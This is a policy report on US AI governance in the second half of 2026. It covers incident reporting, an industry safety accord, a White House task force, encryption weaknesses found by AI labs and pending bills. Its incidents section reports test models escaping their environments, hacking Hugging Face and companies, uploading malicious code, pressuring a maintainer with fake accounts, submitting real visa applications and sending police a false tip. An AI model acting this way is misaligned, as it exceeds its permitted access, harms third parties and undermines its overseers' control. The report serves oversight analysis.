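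Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration in October to require independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). Reviewers with security clearances could meet part of that request without exposing the test tasks. But few people are suitable, and many of them work for or advise the companies whose models they would judge. The president also controls clearances, so the White House could remove a reviewer whose opinion it disliked. If reviewers reported to the congressional intelligence committees as well as to the agencies, they could at least take their findings to someone outside the executive branch.

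## July to December 2026: incidents, a new task force and orders falling due

There is no public sign that President Trump has issued another national security memorandum on AI since June 2026, though a president can keep such a memorandum secret. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counted two directives by September: the executive order and NSPM-11. As far as outsiders can tell, NSPM-11 and NSPM-12 still set the rules, and most of the work they ordered fell due between August and October.

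### What the June memorandums made due

The table lists the orders that bear most directly on sharing information about risks.

| Due | Product | Who had to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| August 11 | Recommended standards for reporting incidents on national security systems | NSA's director |
| September 3 | Classified annex to NSPM-11 | Not named |
| September 3 | Policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements | Committee on National Security Systems and White House budget office |
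| September 10 | Decision on which older security policies to keep | Committee on National Security Systems |
| October 3 | Partnerships to protect AI companies' technology | Pentagon, Energy, intelligence director and NSA |
| October 3 | Exchanges of data and models across networks | Pentagon, Energy, intelligence director and NSA |
| October 3 | Joint strategy for managing AI risks, and common test methods | Pentagon, intelligence director and NSA |
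| About October 10 | Final standards for reporting incidents | Committee on National Security Systems |

The best public evidence that the orders were being carried out is DiMolfetta's December report that the NSA was teaming up with AI companies against foreign spying, which is close to what NSPM-11 called for. The report suggests the NSA was doing the work by December, but it does not establish that the NSA or the other three organizations met the October deadline.

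Outsiders would have trouble telling whether agencies had completed most of the other items, because the annex is secret and many of the exchanges would run on networks the public cannot see. The joint risk strategy should be easier to check, because NSPM-11 provides for its publication after a White House review. But a slow review could have delayed publication even if the agencies finished on time.

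Contractors may notice the results first. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) describes October 3 as the deadline for agencies to overhaul how they buy AI, and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expected agencies to turn NSPM-11's policies into contract requirements. The government could enforce a contract clause requiring suppliers to report dangerous weaknesses, but only against companies that sell to it.

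### Test models on real systems

While agencies worked on these orders, several developers lost control of their tests. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), by the end of July a model OpenAI was testing had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. A few days later, Anthropic said that two of its models had done something similar.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models. According to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies'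 systems during tests. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October 2026, describes a July test in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

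It is harder to establish which American agencies heard about these cases, and when. White House officials must have known about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents by August 4, when they met both companies, along with Google, Meta and Nvidia, to discuss safety. But both incidents were in the news by then, so the meeting is not evidence that either company had warned officials privately. In the British case, a foreign government's testers learned how an American model behaved, and no American directive could require them to tell the US government.

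No federal rule clearly required the companies to report either. The reporting duty Biden imposed had ended in January 2025, and participation in the framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. NSPM-12 would have applied only if a model had affected a national security system.

California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. As passed in 2025, it defines them narrowly. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably fall outside it. The state may pass reports to the federal government but does not have to. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law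 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

A warning before the Hugging Face hack might have been more useful than a prompt report after it. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the hack, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Even a strict rule on reporting incidents would not have brought those concerns to an official's attention, because nothing had gone wrong yet.

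### The companies' accord

The incidents put pressure on the White House and the developers to respond. At the end of September, after meeting with Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (how well a model's behavior matches what its developer intends) and to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to outside evaluations and to reviews by an independent board committee.

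The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord is built around independent audits, but Trump told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as a start.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's new AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

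- **By December 31, 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By January 31, 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments remain voluntary and, as Stan points out, set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They also do not specify who outside the company will see an auditor's findings. If an auditor discovered that a model could guide an attack on a power grid, the board might learn of it while the NSA and CISA did not. By contrast, seven companies explicitly promised the Biden White House in July 2023 that they would share information about risks with governments.

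The accord reaches some companies that officials had found hard to reach. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five developers with CAISI testing agreements in May, so an outside auditor could be a considerable change for them. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but is not among the accord's six signers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that later set these dates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and reports to the president. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*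 (2026).

None of the task force's four leaders comes from Commerce (which houses CAISI), Energy (the nuclear weapons laboratories) or Homeland Security (CISA). Those agencies may still take part in its work. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, attended the December meeting though he is not one of the leaders. But in the power grid case, both the people who had tested the model and those who would have to warn utilities would depend on someone else to raise the matter.

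Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will also reach out to operators of critical infrastructure, along with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and AI companies. A power company could then explain what kind of warning it needs, though the outreach does not give it any right to receive one.

The Force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that this period began when the Force adopted its charter on October 15, which makes the end date February 12, 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement, the period would end on February 1.

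At that first meeting, the Force agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report will assess risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The council normally publishes its reports, so the public might learn from this one about risks that CAISI no longer writes about. But the experts would first need access to what the agencies know, and the most relevant test results may be classified.

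The Force also assigned two jobs that matter for information sharing. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, would run a working group on the companies' accord. That arrangement has presumably changed, since the administration replaced Cairncross in November. Michael's job was to build a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.

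One advantage of putting a Pentagon official in charge is that Michael's office could easily pass a report to the NSA, because the secrecy rules generally treat the Pentagon as one agency. The office could also pass most reports to CISA, but only if someone thought to do so. Companies may be less comfortable with the arrangement, especially Anthropic, which spent the spring in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

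Michael's system will also add to a crowded set of channels, since a developer who discovers something alarming could reasonably call CAISI, the NSA or Gold Eagle. NSM-25's rule on collecting test results in one place still has no public replacement. The Force might eventually supply one, because its chair oversees the intelligence agencies and its members have ready access to the president. But the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited by Stan.

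### The visa applications and the new demand for reports

Anthropic gave the Force its first case within days. In May and August, one of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said the model had not compromised its systems.

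Anthropic also found that a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The dates below come from Hoefer and from *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visa application | May | Late September | October 8 |
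| Nineteen visa applications | August | Late September | October 8 |
| False homicide tip | July | Late September | Early October |

Anthropic told the Force itself on October 9, a day after the State Department, and published its own account that evening. The police complained of a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. In all three cases, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything had happened. Better monitoring could have brought the news forward by months, whereas a rule requiring companies to report an incident as soon as they find it would have done so by perhaps two weeks.

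The Force's leaders responded the same day by announcing that every AI company "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". They told Anthropic that they expected full transparency with the public as well as with those affected, a standard the administration has not applied to its own testing framework.

Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The demand's legal basis is doubtful because a task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one, and the leaders cited no statute. They referred to Trump's "memorandum of understanding" with the developers, which seems to mean the September accord, but that accord has no enforcement mechanism. Curi and colleagues noted that the leaders also did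 not explain what would happen to a company that failed to report.

Companies may comply anyway, because they know from the June export control directive against Anthropic that the government can hurt them by other means. That threat could lead them to promptly report incidents that outsiders were likely to discover. It is less likely to make them report incidents they could keep quiet, because they cannot know how officials will treat them afterward.

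### What counts as an incident

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA gave companies more detail on what to report. Hoefer explains that a control incident differs from an ordinary cyber incident because the AI system is the source of the trouble rather than the target. An event can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company.

The visa applications seem to qualify as a control incident, because nobody told the model to leave the practice site. If a stranger had tricked the model into submitting the forms by hiding instructions in a web page, the agencies would not treat the event as primarily a control incident. The distinction is useful because a company that keeps finding hidden instructions needs better protection against attackers, while one whose models go beyond their instructions without being tricked needs to change its training or test environment.

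The guidance also covers near-misses, events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. For example, a model might try to open the live State Department site and be blocked by a firewall. If ten companies reported similar attempts, NIST could tell other testers to check their firewalls. The guidance provides ways to share reports of incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. It also asks companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and to find the cause before they restart a system. Good logs might have helped Anthropic notice the visa applications sooner.

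A test result like the power grid finding would still fall outside the guidance. Whether Michael's system will include requests for such results depends on how broadly the Force interprets the "other issues" it wants to hear about.

Hoefer also raises the problem of liability. A candid report would explain what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, and a plaintiff or prosecutor would want that information. OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit in California over the Hugging Face hack, Duball reported. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act may not protect a company that reports its own model's misconduct. Hoefer cites the research group GovAI, which has recommended extending reporting rules to near-misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. One way would be to bar plaintiffs from using a report in court but let them prove the same facts by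 other means.

### Unpublished discoveries about encryption

The other major case that autumn was the progress on breaking encryption that VandeHei described. Companies told officials about it months before the public heard.

On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed part of the story. They announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. It also told them to remove several older methods, including some that websites widely use.

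The warning led to some confusion. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went further than the agency had. A discovery can weaken an encryption method without making it practical to break. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published results about some of the newer, quantum-resistant methods, but The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency said the unpublished discoveries were separate from those results.

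On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that "protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the cryptography. Alspach (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards that federal agencies want organizations to adopt.

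These accounts make it possible to reconstruct roughly who knew what:

| Group | What it is known to have learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and CAISI | Private briefings from the companies | Months before December |
| CISA and the cyber director's office | That companies had disclosed weaknesses in current cryptography | By December 2 |
| Owners of national security systems | That they should switch faster, and which methods to remove | Around December 2 |
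| The public | That weaknesses exist, but not in which methods or how they work | December 2 to 5 |

CISA may have known much earlier. If not, it had little time to prepare advice for the banks, hospitals and power companies that would have to act on the warning.

The companies had no known duty to tell the government. The test in Executive Order 14409 measures a model's hacking ability, but the danger here came from a mathematical proof, which anyone who obtained it could use without the model. The government probably could not have classified the companies' own work, so secrecy depended mainly on the companies' willingness to maintain it.

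There was a strong case for withholding the details. A software maker can fix an ordinary flaw in weeks, but replacing encryption across the internet takes years, and a published attack would be available to every criminal and intelligence service in the meantime. Even a vague warning carries some risk, because a mathematician or a rival laboratory with thousands of AI agents will search with more confidence after learning that a weakness exists. Naming the affected encryption method would make that search much easier.

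Delaying the encryption upgrade is also risky, because new encryption cannot protect messages that a foreign service has already copied. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data they hope to read once AI breakthroughs mature.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a way to judge how urgently encryption needs to be replaced. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years the switch will take, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, an attacker will be able to read some data that must still be secret.

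Suppose a utility's plans must stay secret for ten years, the utility needs five years to switch, and the old encryption will fail in 12. A message sent four years from now would have to stay secret until year 14, two years after the encryption fails. The same is true of everything the utility sends between year two and the switch in year five, so three years of messages are at risk. If the new discoveries bring the failure forward to year ten, all five years of messages are at risk.

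By this measure, a few months of secrecy did limited harm if officials used the time to prepare the switch, and more if it delayed organizations that would have started immediately. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because neither the government nor the companies have revealed how much sooner they now expect the old encryption to fail. A hospital that can afford to replace only some of its systems this year also cannot tell which ones matter most.

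The December warning was much like a tear-line summary. It probably worked better for the owners of national security systems, who must follow NSA directives, than for everyone else. An ordinary company had to decide how much to spend based on a warning that described the threat as serious but not immediate. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft backed the government's advice in a joint statement, which may have persuaded some companies to act.

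### Bills that would require testing

Congress has not passed a law on any of this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would give the government much more power to find out what AI companies know. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

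| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | What the government could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Compliance with safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | A license before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

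The SAFE AI Act would do the most to solve the problem of late discovery. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it, even internally, so they could discover months before release that it could attack power grids. The other two bills would put an independent organization between the company and the government. That would require fewer federal staff, but the regulator would know only what the organization had tested and reported.

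A Commerce regulator would still need to pass what it learned to the NSA, CISA and the utilities, and Biden's reporting duty was weak on this point. A new law could require Commerce to send urgent findings to CISA within a set number of days, and could give Commerce a way to share classified details with people who have clearances.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That would give them a reason to test more carefully, since Hugging Face could seek damages if a model hacked it again. But liability could make them more reluctant to write candid incident reports, unless Congress protected those reports.

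Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but criticize its timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028.

None of the bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, which should help. But Trump has opposed federal AI legislation and could veto a bill. So far, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.
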